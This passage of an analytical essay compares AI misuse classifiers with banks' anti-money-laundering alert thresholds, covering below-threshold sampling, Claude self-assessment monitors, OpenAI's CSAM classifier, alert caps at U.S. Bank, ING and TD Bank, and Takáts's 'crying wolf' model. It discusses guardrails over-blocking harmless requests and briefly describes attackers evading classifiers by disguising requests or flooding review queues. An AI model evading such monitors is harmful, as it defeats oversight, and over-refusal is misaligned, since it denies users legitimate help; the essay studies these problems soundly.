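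Sampling just below the threshold requires reading far fewer conversations. Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below it. About 1 in 1,700 of those conversations is harmful, so reading 5,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the other 40 misses are spread over 9.9 million conversations with lower scores, where the same chance would take a sample of about 740,000.

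The misses that matter most may be those that score far below the threshold. An attacker who disguises a request well, like those who had a model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", may get such a score. Banks have the same problem, because the activity of a launderer whose method matches no scenario won't fall just below any bank's threshold.

A developer can also run a new threshold silently, recording what it would have blocked without blocking it, as Anthropic's researchers did with their newest classifiers. This shows how many more requests a stricter threshold would stop, and reviewers only have to read the requests that only one of the two thresholds would block. The test doesn't reveal harmful requests that score below both thresholds. It also can't show how people will react to the new threshold, since nobody rewords a request that went through. During the test, harmful requests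 that only the stricter threshold would block still get answers.

OpenAI often avoids that last problem by launching a new model under stricter policies, then adjusting them as it learns about the risks in real use. It applies the policies with Safety Reasoner, a model it trained to match experts' judgements about whether something breaks a written policy. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. In banking terms, OpenAI starts with a low threshold and tests above the line, so early users get extra false alarms.

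Banks' approach of testing below the threshold needs a reference for what counts as a miss, and a stronger classifier can serve as one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested a monitor at Anthropic this way. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

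The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall across all harmful conversations. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught 78% of those, these catches would make up only 62% of the total. Self-assessment could also catch some that the stronger classifier misses. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A test that treats the stronger classifier as always right would count any harmful conversation it missed, but self-assessment caught, as a false positive.

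The two classifiers may also miss the same cases, and comparing them would then make both look better than they are. Someone who has tricked Claude into treating a request as innocent may also have tricked its self-assessment, because the same model does both. Deloitte suggests a similar shortcut for banks, using a model trained on analysts' past decisions to help with below-the-line reviews. The model would be faster and more consistent than the analysts but would probably repeat their mistakes.

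Testers can get around the rarity of harmful requests by inventing them, because they then know which ones the classifier should flag. If they write 1,000 and the classifier flags 900, its recall on requests of that kind is between about 88% and 92%, whether real harmful requests are one in a thousand or one in a million. But real attackers may write differently. Paying outsiders to attack the system helps, though the result still covers only attacks that somebody thought of. The test also can't measure precision in real use, which depends on the base rate of harmful requests.

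### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Developers can test on a large number of real cases for one kind of harm, child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM. Platforms already had tools that match uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, and a few classifiers that look for new ones. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the classifier. This is the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free safety software and was a partner in the launch.

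The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives US reports of such images, gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. Banks rarely have that kind of confirmation, and developers have far fewer confirmed attempts to build a biological weapon.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that in offline tests on images with known labels, the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed two and a half to four times as large a share of the images of Black children. They credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such model cards. ROOST adds that the classifier is also weaker on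 images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

A bank that found such a gap between two groups of customers could give each group its own threshold. That would be hard to do here, because the system would have to guess a child's race before deciding whether to flag the image. A platform could lower the threshold for all images, which would catch more abuse of Black children but also cause more false alarms across all groups. The better remedy is a classifier that works equally well for children of every race, which changing the threshold can't achieve.

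OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on user-uploaded images and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first two figures. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 10 showed abuse, the new one would flag 52 and still find 10, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

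This is a real improvement, but it is measured only against another tool. Images that both tools miss don't affect the comparison, so "about the same number" could mean most of the abuse or much less. Finding out which would require a search among images that neither tool flags.

According to ROOST, the card also explains why a classifier's precision can differ greatly between a test set and live use. One reason is the base rate. Suppose a classifier has 85% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its precision would be 99.4% on a test set in which half of the images show abuse, but 1.7% on a platform where 1 in 10,000 uploads shows abuse. A platform that planned its review team around the 99.4% figure would have far too few reviewers.

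Results from OpenAI's early partners also need careful reading, because they measure different things. At fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, Newsroom America reports. That figure is precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of image. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This resembles the share of bank alerts that end in a SAR, because it depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

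### When harm is extremely rare or nobody keeps logs

Below-the-line testing should carry over reasonably well to harms that occur once every few thousand conversations near the threshold. A developer who read 5,000 of those conversations a month would probably find at least one case. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, any random sample small enough to review would almost always contain no cases, whether or not the guardrail worked. Finding a miss would still show that the threshold is too high, but finding none wouldn't show that it is low enough.

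A targeted search does better. If one in a million conversations is harmful, 10 million conversations a day include 10 harmful ones. Suppose the developer later runs a slow, compute-intensive classifier over all the logs, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 harmful ones a day. Ten or eleven reviewers could read them all and would find most of what the live guardrail had missed. But the developer can only estimate the 90% recall from invented requests and the few real cases it knows about. It would be relying on the slow classifier to recognise attacks that got past the live guardrail.

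Even this search needs logs. US banks have to keep transaction records for years, so a bank can rerun last year's payments under a new threshold and have an analyst open any case that looks odd. Some business customers use AI models under agreements that the developer won't store their conversations. The developer can still run two classifiers during a conversation and count how often they disagree. But no reviewer can go back to see which was right, so the count may reveal a problem without showing whether the threshold should go up or down. Below-the-line testing works for this traffic only if the customer keeps its own logs and reviews them.

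Some traffic may never reach the classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A sample of low-scoring conversations would have missed them all, because they had no scores. To find such a gap, a developer has to compare the number of conversations its models handled with the number its classifiers checked.

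## What happens when the number of reviewers decides the threshold?

Tests below the line can show a bank that its threshold is too high, but lowering it produces more alerts for analysts to review. If the bank won't hire more analysts, it tends to set the threshold so that the existing ones can handle the alerts. U.S. Bank, the Dutch bank ING and TD Bank all paid large penalties after fitting their monitoring to their staff or budget.

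A small staff shortage can create a long backlog. Suppose a bank has ten analysts (the figures are invented). Each spends six hours a day on alerts, at 12 minutes an alert, so the team reads 300 a day. The system raises 330. After a year of 250 working days, 7,500 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take the oldest first, a new alert waits five weeks, and after a second year the wait is ten weeks. Hiring one more analyst at the end of the first year would only stop the backlog from growing. A second new analyst would take a year to clear it.

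The manager has cheaper options. The analysts could spend just under 11 minutes on each alert, or the bank could raise its thresholds until the system produces only 300 alerts, or set the system to stop at 300. Each option changes which launderers the bank misses. But the bank will record the decision as a hiring freeze or a more efficient process, and nobody will have formally agreed to accept more crime to save one analyst's salary.

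Another drawback of a cap is that the real threshold changes with the number of alerts. A cap of 300 alerts a day makes no difference on a day with 250, but it discards half the alerts on a day with 600. Whether an analyst looks at a customer then depends on what other customers did that day. A launderer who knew about the cap could fill it with decoy alerts.

### Caps at U.S. Bank and ING

From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The software had 22 scenarios, and the bank capped alerts from the six that raised the most. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. One employee wrote in their notes that the number of alerts they worked was "based solely on staffing levels".

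The bank knew what it was missing because of the caps, since it sampled the cases just below them. In November 2011, its staff concluded that half of the transactions they had sampled over the past year had led to a SAR. If each alert cost $150, the figure in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, these reports would have cost U.S. Bank about $300 each, compared with an average of about $3,750 at the surveyed banks. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

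Besides capping alerts, the bank also set its scenarios to generate no new alerts on an account for 90 days after it triggered one, however suspicious its new activity looked. A 2013 review of just three scenarios found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating. Another review that year found that wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

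The people running the programme understood the problem. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue that the bank should review more alerts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, warned the bank several times against limiting its monitoring to fit the size of its staff. The bank took steps to conceal the caps from the OCC. In 2013 employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that named the caps as a risk, but the chief compliance officer removed those references.

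U.S. Bank later searched its old transactions and filed 2,121 late SARs, covering more than $700 million. Suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of them. The searches covered only six-month periods, so the total number of missed SARs must be higher. The bank's parent company forfeited $528 million under an agreement with prosecutors, and the OCC fined the bank $75 million. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but agreed to accept $70 million if the parent company paid the prosecutors in full.

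ING's Dutch business set much lower caps. For several kinds of alert, its system stopped after three a day. *Investigation Houston* (2018), the Dutch prosecutors' statement of facts for 2010 to 2016, concludes that staff capacity largely determined the caps. An internal recommendation proposed trimming surplus alerts to "reduce the workload", and someone had added that the bank was already doing this.

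With only three places a day, the ranking of alerts mattered a great deal. ING ranked accounts by percentage change, so a small payment could rank above a much larger one. In the prosecutors' example, a €10,000 payment in an account that normally handles €100 ranks above a €99 million payment in an account that normally handles €1 million, because the first is a 100-fold jump and the second is a 99-fold jump.

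ING never sampled the alerts it had cut off. According to an internal memo, the bank had for years monitored only "the tip of the iceberg". U.S. Bank could estimate its misses from its own tests, but Dutch prosecutors concluded that nobody could now work out how many signals ING had missed. Junior staff knew about serious failings, but little of this reached senior managers. When warnings did reach them, including some from the Dutch central bank, they passed them back down without properly checking that anyone had fixed the problem.

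Of the €775 million ING paid, €675 million was a fine and €100 million represented what it had underspent on compliance staff, according to BusinessWorld's *ING to pay $900 million to end Dutch money laundering probe*. The fine was nearly seven times the saving, but it came in 2018. A manager who turned down a request for more analysts in 2012 would have seen the saving in that year's accounts.

### A flat budget at TD Bank

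TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept its alerts down mainly by leaving domestic electronic transfers, most checks and several other kinds of payment out of its automated monitoring. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), this excluded 92% of transactions from January 2018 to April 2024, and 74% of their total value, or $18.3 trillion. Much of that money was harmless, since the electronic transfers include wages and household bills. But when a regulator asked about the gap, the bank couldn't find any past analysis that justified it.

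TD Bank's executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), managers applied this policy to high-risk countries by approving only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries from the monitoring list but not add them. Adding every high-risk country to the cash machine scenarios would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. TD admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

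One of TD's thresholds could almost never produce an alert. The bank monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with a scenario designed for wire transfers. The scenario was triggered by at least $10,000 arriving within five business days, but Zelle limited customers to $10,000 in 30 days. TD still told the OCC that it had scenarios monitoring Zelle.

TD's executives had studied U.S. Bank's case, and one assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, did a lot of work below each of its thresholds. In fact, TD had effectively stopped testing below its thresholds by the beginning of 2018 for lack of resources, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

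In 2012, 2019 and 2020, TD employees proposed monitoring domestic transfers, without success. The bank's directors received auditors' findings that scenario reviews were overdue, and the board of its US parent heard that inadequate staffing was a root cause of persistent problems. Meanwhile, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The leader of one, Da Ying Sze, sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day. TD had switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011, supposedly to recalibrate them, and they stayed off until late 2022.

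TD became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, and it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). FinCEN said TD had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

### Do overloaded reviewers get worse?

A bank can also let the alerts pile up. ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, had a system that consistently raised more alerts than its staff could handle, according to the prosecutors' statement of facts, *Investigation Guardian* (2021). The bank hired more people, but the backlog lasted for years and grew again in 2019. ABN AMRO paid €480 million to settle the case, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021).

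ABN AMRO's backlog was visible, and the bank's own auditors and the central bank had been pointing to it since 2014. A system that caps daily alerts hides the same shortage of analysts, because they can finish the day's alerts and report that nothing is overdue.

Overloaded teams may also do worse work. ING's system raised alerts about a trader in women's underwear who laundered about €150 million, but staff dismissed them with almost no investigation, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018). At TD, more than 70,000 alerts were overdue in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD also brought in contractors, whose work some employees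 called "shoddy". At another bank that FinCEN penalised, analysts were reviewing an average of 100 alerts a day, according to the consultancy Compliance Services Group. If each analyst reviewed that many, an eight-hour day allowed less than five minutes per alert.

These cases don't prove that the workload caused the mistakes. ING's reviewers sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, and ABN AMRO's often had incomplete customer files, so both might have made mistakes even with a lighter workload. A bank or an AI developer could test the effect of workload by adding cases with known answers to the queue and comparing how many its reviewers get right when they are busy and when they aren't.

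Where the threshold should be depends partly on how well analysts work when they have less time for each alert. Suppose 4% of the ten analysts' 300 daily alerts deserve a report. That is 12 cases, and at 12 minutes per alert the analysts recognise 90% of them, or 10.8 a day on average. The bank then lowers its threshold and doubles the alerts to 600 without hiring anyone, which leaves six minutes for each. Of the extra 300 alerts, 2% deserve a report, so there are now 18 cases. If the analysts recognise only 60% of these, they still find 10.8 a day, and if their hit rate falls any further, they find fewer cases than they did before.

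### Which guardrail decisions need a reviewer?

Automatic blocks need no reviewer, so a developer doesn't have a bank's reason to cap them. A classifier that blocks 5,000 requests a day can block 50,000 without any new staff. Anthropic's researchers did choose in advance what share of a set of chats their classifiers would flag, which is a little like U.S. Bank's monthly quota, but they used that share to set a threshold and then kept it fixed. If attacks increased tenfold, the blocks would increase too, whereas U.S. Bank's capped scenarios would have stopped at the usual number of alerts.

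Account bans, appeals and investigations of organised misuse usually need human reviewers. Suppose a developer's systems flag 400 accounts a day for a possible ban, and a reviewer needs half an hour to read each account's history. Reviewing them all would take 25 people working eight-hour days. With only 15, the queue would grow by 160 accounts a day and reach 4,800 within a month, and the accounts in it could still use the model.

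TD Bank had a similar queue of customers it had decided to drop. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers awaiting closure received more than $5 billion into their accounts. When TD began to clear its overdue alerts, closure requests jumped by 62.5% and the backlog moved to the team that handled them. An AI developer that hires people to read flags, but nobody to decide on bans and appeals, should expect its backlog to move to those decisions too.

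The developer could let the classifier ban accounts without human review. That would clear the first queue, but wrongly banned users would appeal, and their appeals would form a second one. Attackers can also fill a review queue on purpose, with far less effort than a launderer would need, because a script can send thousands of alarming prompts in an hour.

Anthropic has passed some of the reviewing to business customers that don't let it keep their conversations. Its safeguards had screened these customers' requests one at a time, so they could miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking ones. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November, the conversations sit in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*,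 Pogorelec (2026) reports that automated systems search the conversations for patterns across requests and open a "Safety Case" when they find a likely threat. The customer's security team collects the case, which contains no prompts or answers, and investigates. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams at regulated firms now have an alert queue to staff.

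The customer's team may well be better at reviewing alerts. If Tom's hospital used the system, a colleague could look up what he had asked for and then ask him why. The colleague would then have something closer to a bank's customer file than anything available to an outside reviewer.

But in this arrangement the customer pays the reviewers, while Anthropic, or in some versions the cloud provider, runs the detector. Whoever runs it has less reason to hold down false alerts than a bank that pays its own analysts. A customer with three security staff might start dismissing cases as quickly as ING did, and Anthropic's employees couldn't read the conversations to find out what the customer had missed. If the customer itself is misusing the model, it receives the alerts about its own misuse.

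OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Its system is called Private Safety Processing, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* explains.

To judge whether a developer has enough reviewers, outsiders would need to know how many people read the flags, how long the oldest flag has waited, and how often sampling just below the threshold finds real harm. They can't get this from a published refusal rate. U.S. Bank had similar numbers by 2011, and the public learned them when FinCEN penalized the bank in 2018.

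## Why do banks report activity they do not find suspicious?

U.S. Bank and TD Bank reported too little, but American officials have complained for more than twenty years that banks also report too much. In his 2004 speech, Fox described "defensive filing", in which a bank files a suspicious activity report on something "that really is not suspicious". He said FinCEN had data and anecdotes showing that banks were doing this, often on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers.

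Fox blamed the banks only in part. He thought they were right to fear any government action that made them look soft on money laundering or, worse, on terrorism. Some of that fear came from a recent case in which a Mississippi bank forfeited $40 million to federal prosecutors for failing to file SARs and for filing inaccurate ones. Fox worried that prosecutors were starting to treat failures as crimes when Congress had meant regulators to handle them with civil penalties. Most bankers heard only the bank's name and the size of the penalty. They couldn't tell which mistakes to avoid, so filing more reports seemed safe.

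Examiners added to the pressure. "Zero tolerance" had become common in inspections, and Fox had heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by how many SARs similar-sized banks filed. By that standard, a bank with unusually honest customers looks negligent unless it files more reports. If its competitors also file more, the normal number keeps rising.

People often asked Fox why FinCEN would mind having more information. He conceded that storage was cheap and that software might learn to sort the reports. But he argued that reports on activity that banks did not find suspicious made SARs as a whole less valuable to investigators, and that they put records of people's transactions into a government database for no good reason.

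### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts turned this complaint into a mathematical model, named after the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. It has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it makes five main assumptions:

- The bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report. In the model, the government learns only whether the bank filed one.
- The government fines the bank for not reporting laundering that it later prosecutes, but never for reporting a lawful payment.
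- The bank is never certain, because any transaction could be laundering.
- The bank has to monitor transactions as well as report them, and both cost money.
- Nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew when it made its decision.

The second assumption was close to American practice. A bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader. The case made the newspapers, but regulators had no legal reason to fine a bank for such a mistake.

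When the bank monitors a transaction, it receives a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. Let α be the base rate of laundering and δ the accuracy of the signal, meaning the probability that laundering gives a high signal and also the probability that a lawful payment gives a low one. The chance that a transaction is laundering is then

after a high signal: αδ ÷ (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

after a low signal: α(1 − δ) ÷ (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

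Suppose the base rate is 1% and the signal is 90% accurate. Out of 10,000 transactions, the bank would see the following.

| | Laundering | Lawful | Total | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High signal** | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| **Low signal** | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.11% |

An investigator would want the 1,080 transactions with a high signal. Whether the bank reports only those depends on the fine. Suppose that each report costs the bank $10, monitoring is free, and the government discovers 10% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. The expected fine for not reporting a transaction is then the chance of laundering × 10% × the fine, and the bank reports the transaction when this exceeds $10. It therefore reports high-signal transactions once the fine exceeds $1,200, and low-signal ones as well once the fine exceeds $89,200.

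If the fine is below $1,200, the bank files no reports. Between $1,200 and $89,200, it reports only the 1,080 high-signal transactions. Above $89,200, it reports all 10,000. The extra 8,920 reports include only 10 crimes, and the government can't tell these reports from the other 1,080. So a reported transaction now has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random.

Takáts's formulas for the lowest and highest useful fines give the same two limits if monitoring costs nothing and the discovery rate is fixed at 10%. In the full model, though, the government chooses how hard to investigate. A high-signal transaction is 74 times as likely to be laundering as a low-signal one, so the government would investigate reported transactions 74 times as hard. It can't do that if it already discovers 10% of unreported laundering. The full model could hold if, for example, the government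 discovered 1% of unreported laundering and 74% of reported laundering. Useful fines would then range from $12,000 to $892,000.

In that version, the government uncovers 67% of all laundering as long as the fine stays in the useful range. If a higher fine makes the bank report every transaction, none stands out, so none is worth more than a brief look. The share uncovered then falls to 9%, the same as with no reports at all.

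### Lower fines, or a fee for each report

Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines. He argues that a government that doesn't know the useful range of fines should set them low, because a bank that reports everything is as uninformative as one that reports nothing, and costs more to run.

He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so banks are more likely to be caught and a smaller fine is enough to keep them honest. If the discovery rate in the simple example doubles to 20%, the useful range of fines halves, to between $600 and $44,600. A $60,000 fine, which worked before, would now make the bank report everything. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased both investigations and fines.

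The other remedy is to charge banks for each report. Suppose Congress has set the fine at $500,000 and won't lower it. In the simple example, a bank that stays silent about a low-signal transaction now faces an expected fine of $56, so it would rather spend $10 to report it. A $100 fee would stop these reports. The bank would still report high-signal transactions, because the expected fine for staying silent about one is about $4,200. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, since the fees are meant to change behaviour, not raise money.

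Sometimes no fine works without a fee. Suppose a report costs $1 and monitoring costs $10 per transaction. If the fine is below $11,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Above $11,000, it monitors but reports everything because reports are cheap. With a $9 fee, a fine between about $12,300 and $89,200 would lead the bank to monitor without reporting everything. Takáts expected technology to make reports cheaper over time, which would strengthen the case for a fee.

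Lower fines look riskier after the cases of U.S. Bank and TD Bank. Takáts treats banks as "honest informants", but U.S. Bank hid its caps from its regulator, and a smaller penalty would have given it even more reason to save on staff. In the model, a single fine is meant to make the bank both monitor and report selectively. Regulators could separate the two by penalizing banks heavily for leaving payments unmonitored and being lenient with an analyst who reviewed a case and reached the wrong conclusion. The FFIEC manual already asks examiners for that leniency, but Fox's stories suggest that banks haven't always been able to count on it.

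### Do the numbers show crying wolf?

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered barely changed.

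This fits the model, but it is weak evidence. Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that tightened the rules for banks, and three years before FinCEN began these fines, though other fines were already rising. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. If a SAR led police to a drug trafficker, the result might appear in the statistics as a drug conviction.

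Banks have kept filing more suspicious activity reports (SARs). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* estimated that banks would have filed about 600,000 SARs in 2014 if the trend from before 2001 had continued. They filed 927,000, although the law had not changed what they had to report. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports that banks and credit unions filed more than 2.19 million in 2025.

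Casinos, money transmitters and other businesses also file SARs. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs from all filers, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. (Forvis Mazars gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025. The different start dates can't explain a gap that large, so the two series shouldn't be mixed.) A few companies' policies could account for much of the growth, since the ten largest filers filed about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

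These totals can't show how many reports are defensive. Some of the growth probably comes from more crime or better detection. Check fraud was the category banks reported most often from 2022 to 2024, and a bank that reports a forged check has good reason to be suspicious.

Investigators also have more information than they do in the model, because a real SAR includes a written account of what happened. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), Maisha Horton, a senior agent in the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency, calls this account the most important part of a SAR. A bank that explains its reasons there can show investigators which of its reports it takes seriously, as long as someone reads the accounts.

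Often nobody reads a report until an investigator searches for the name of someone in it. Officials ran 63.9 million searches of bank reports and similar filings in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. Of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal arm opened that year, 88.6% had at least one such filing on the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. When an agent searches for a suspect's name, pointless reports on other people do not get in the way.

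Extra reports do more damage when agents are looking for new cases. In large districts, Horton's agency downloads thousands of SARs a month and has to sort them quickly. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," she told Adams & Reese. Takáts's model therefore fits SARs much better when agents use them as tips than when they use them as an archive. The privacy harm that Fox raised applies to both uses.

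### Could more reports mean laxer banks?

*Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, offers a different explanation for high SAR counts. It argues that banks under pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting standards, which attracts criminals. Such a bank reports a smaller share of the suspicious activity it handles, but it handles so much more that it files more reports in total. If a strict bank has 100 suspicious customers and reports 90% of them, it files 90 reports. A lax bank that attracts 200 and reports 60% files 120.

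The researchers compared SAR filings across US counties. Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits, and so faced less competition, had fewer SARs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this concentration was associated with 11–16% fewer SARs. More profitable banks also filed fewer SARs.

Counties with more crime might have less profitable banks, so the researchers also looked at a change in banks' finances that was unrelated to local crime. The shale gas boom brought unexpected deposits to some banks, and SARs fell in counties in other states where those banks had branches. This is good evidence that a bank's finances affect SAR numbers. The evidence that standards became laxer is less direct, because nobody can observe unreported suspicious activity and the researchers had to infer it with a statistical model.

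Gao and colleagues also tested whether banks file extra SARs mainly to protect themselves from fines. They argue that, if so, the number of SARs shouldn't predict later violations. Banks that filed more SARs were more likely to be penalised later, which suggests that these banks had more criminal customers. But a bank that expects trouble with its regulator has a strong reason to file defensively. It may still be penalised for what it did earlier, so the data would show the same pattern.

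A bank could also save money by leaving some payments unmonitored, as TD Bank did, while reporting almost everything its analysts do see. Its high SAR count would reassure an examiner who compared it with other banks' counts.

Counting the accounts that an AI developer flags for misuse would have the same problem. If the developer loosens its guardrails to win customers, people seeking harmful help may move to its model, and the number of flagged accounts could rise even though the system catches a smaller share of these people.

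### Two attempts to discourage needless reports

In March 2025 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, announced a sanction against a payment company that had regularly filed unfounded reports. White & Case's *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports* describes this as the first time BaFin had punished a company for filing too many unfiltered reports. The company was apparently Ratepay, which BaFin fined €25,000 that month, according to Vixio's *German Regulator Fines Nexi €30,000 Over AML Failings* (2025).

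The fine adds the penalty for false alarms that Takáts found missing. Nobody can check what a company knew at the time, but BaFin didn't have to base its case on a single bad decision. It treated the unfounded reports as evidence that the company lacked a proper system for detecting suspicious transactions. The same approach could work for guardrails, because a tester may not be able to prove that one block was unreasonable but can show that a classifier regularly blocks harmless chemistry homework.

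The penalty was small, however. BaFin had fined Deutsche Bank €170,000 for filing reports late (BaFin, *Money laundering prevention*, 2023), so a company that compared the two fines might still prefer to file too much. It would also struggle to know what counts as too much. According to White & Case, a German company must report on much weaker suspicion than police need to open an investigation, and it isn't supposed to investigate the facts first.

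American regulators instead made it easier not to file. In their October 2025 answers, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to ease banks' worries about deposits near $10,000 and about leaving decisions not to file undocumented. FinCEN quoted a Treasury official as saying the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The first answer deals with transactions below the $10,000 limit, which were the third most frequent category in banks' SARs in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars. Many of those reports may still describe real attempts to avoid the cash report.

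Whether banks must document a decision not to file could matter more than it seems. In Takáts's model, the extra cost of filing compared with not filing restrains the bank's reporting. If a report costs $10 and a memo justifying not filing costs $8, filing costs only $2 more. In the simple example, the memo therefore lowers the highest useful fine from $89,200 to $17,840.

But the regulators said the answers don't change any legal requirement. A bank that misses a launderer still faces the same penalties, and a memo might be its best defence. Cautious banks may therefore keep writing memos, or keep filing reports. The 2025 totals can't show how banks responded, because the answers came out less than three months before the end of the year. In 2026, regulators proposed changing the rules themselves.

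### Do guardrails cry wolf?

In Takáts's model, excess SARs make the others less useful because someone has to use them to choose whom to investigate. A classifier's blocks don't affect each other this way. It stops a request for a bioweapon recipe just as well if it has also blocked a thousand harmless questions that day, though the people who asked those questions go without answers. A developer could therefore block far too much without lowering recall, the share of harmful requests its guardrail stops, and so wouldn't discover the problem by measuring recall.

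Users can provide the warning. Marta can't complain to her bank or move her account over a SAR she never hears about, but Tom can switch to a competitor as soon as the classifier stops him. If he leaves, the developer loses money, much as a bank would if it were charged a fee per report. Some of Takáts's other assumptions also fit guardrails poorly. A developer that keeps logs can later check the input its classifier received and the score it gave. Monitoring also takes little compute, at least for a system like Anthropic's linear probe.

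How well this brake works depends on what the developer expects to lose from failing to block a harmful request. Suppose one wrongful block in 200 causes a subscriber who pays $240 a year to cancel. Each wrongful block then costs the developer about $1.20. The time a user loses affects that figure only if it leads the user to cancel. If the developer expects to lose an average of $10,000 from each harmful request it misses, through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity, it does best to block any request with more than about a 1 in 8,300 chance of being harmful.

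The fear of losing customers is an even weaker brake when few people are affected. Microbiologists make up a tiny share of a chatbot's customers, so a developer could lose most of them without a visible drop in revenue. The developer might still care about their work or what they say in public, but those are separate motives.

Some users can't switch models on their own. If Tom's hospital has a contract for one model, he has to persuade his employer to change it, and the manager who signed the contract may never have seen a block. Switching also achieves little if every leading developer blocks the same requests. This could easily happen after a serious attack, when no company would want to have the loosest guardrail. Examiners put banks under similar pressure to match each other by comparing their SAR counts.

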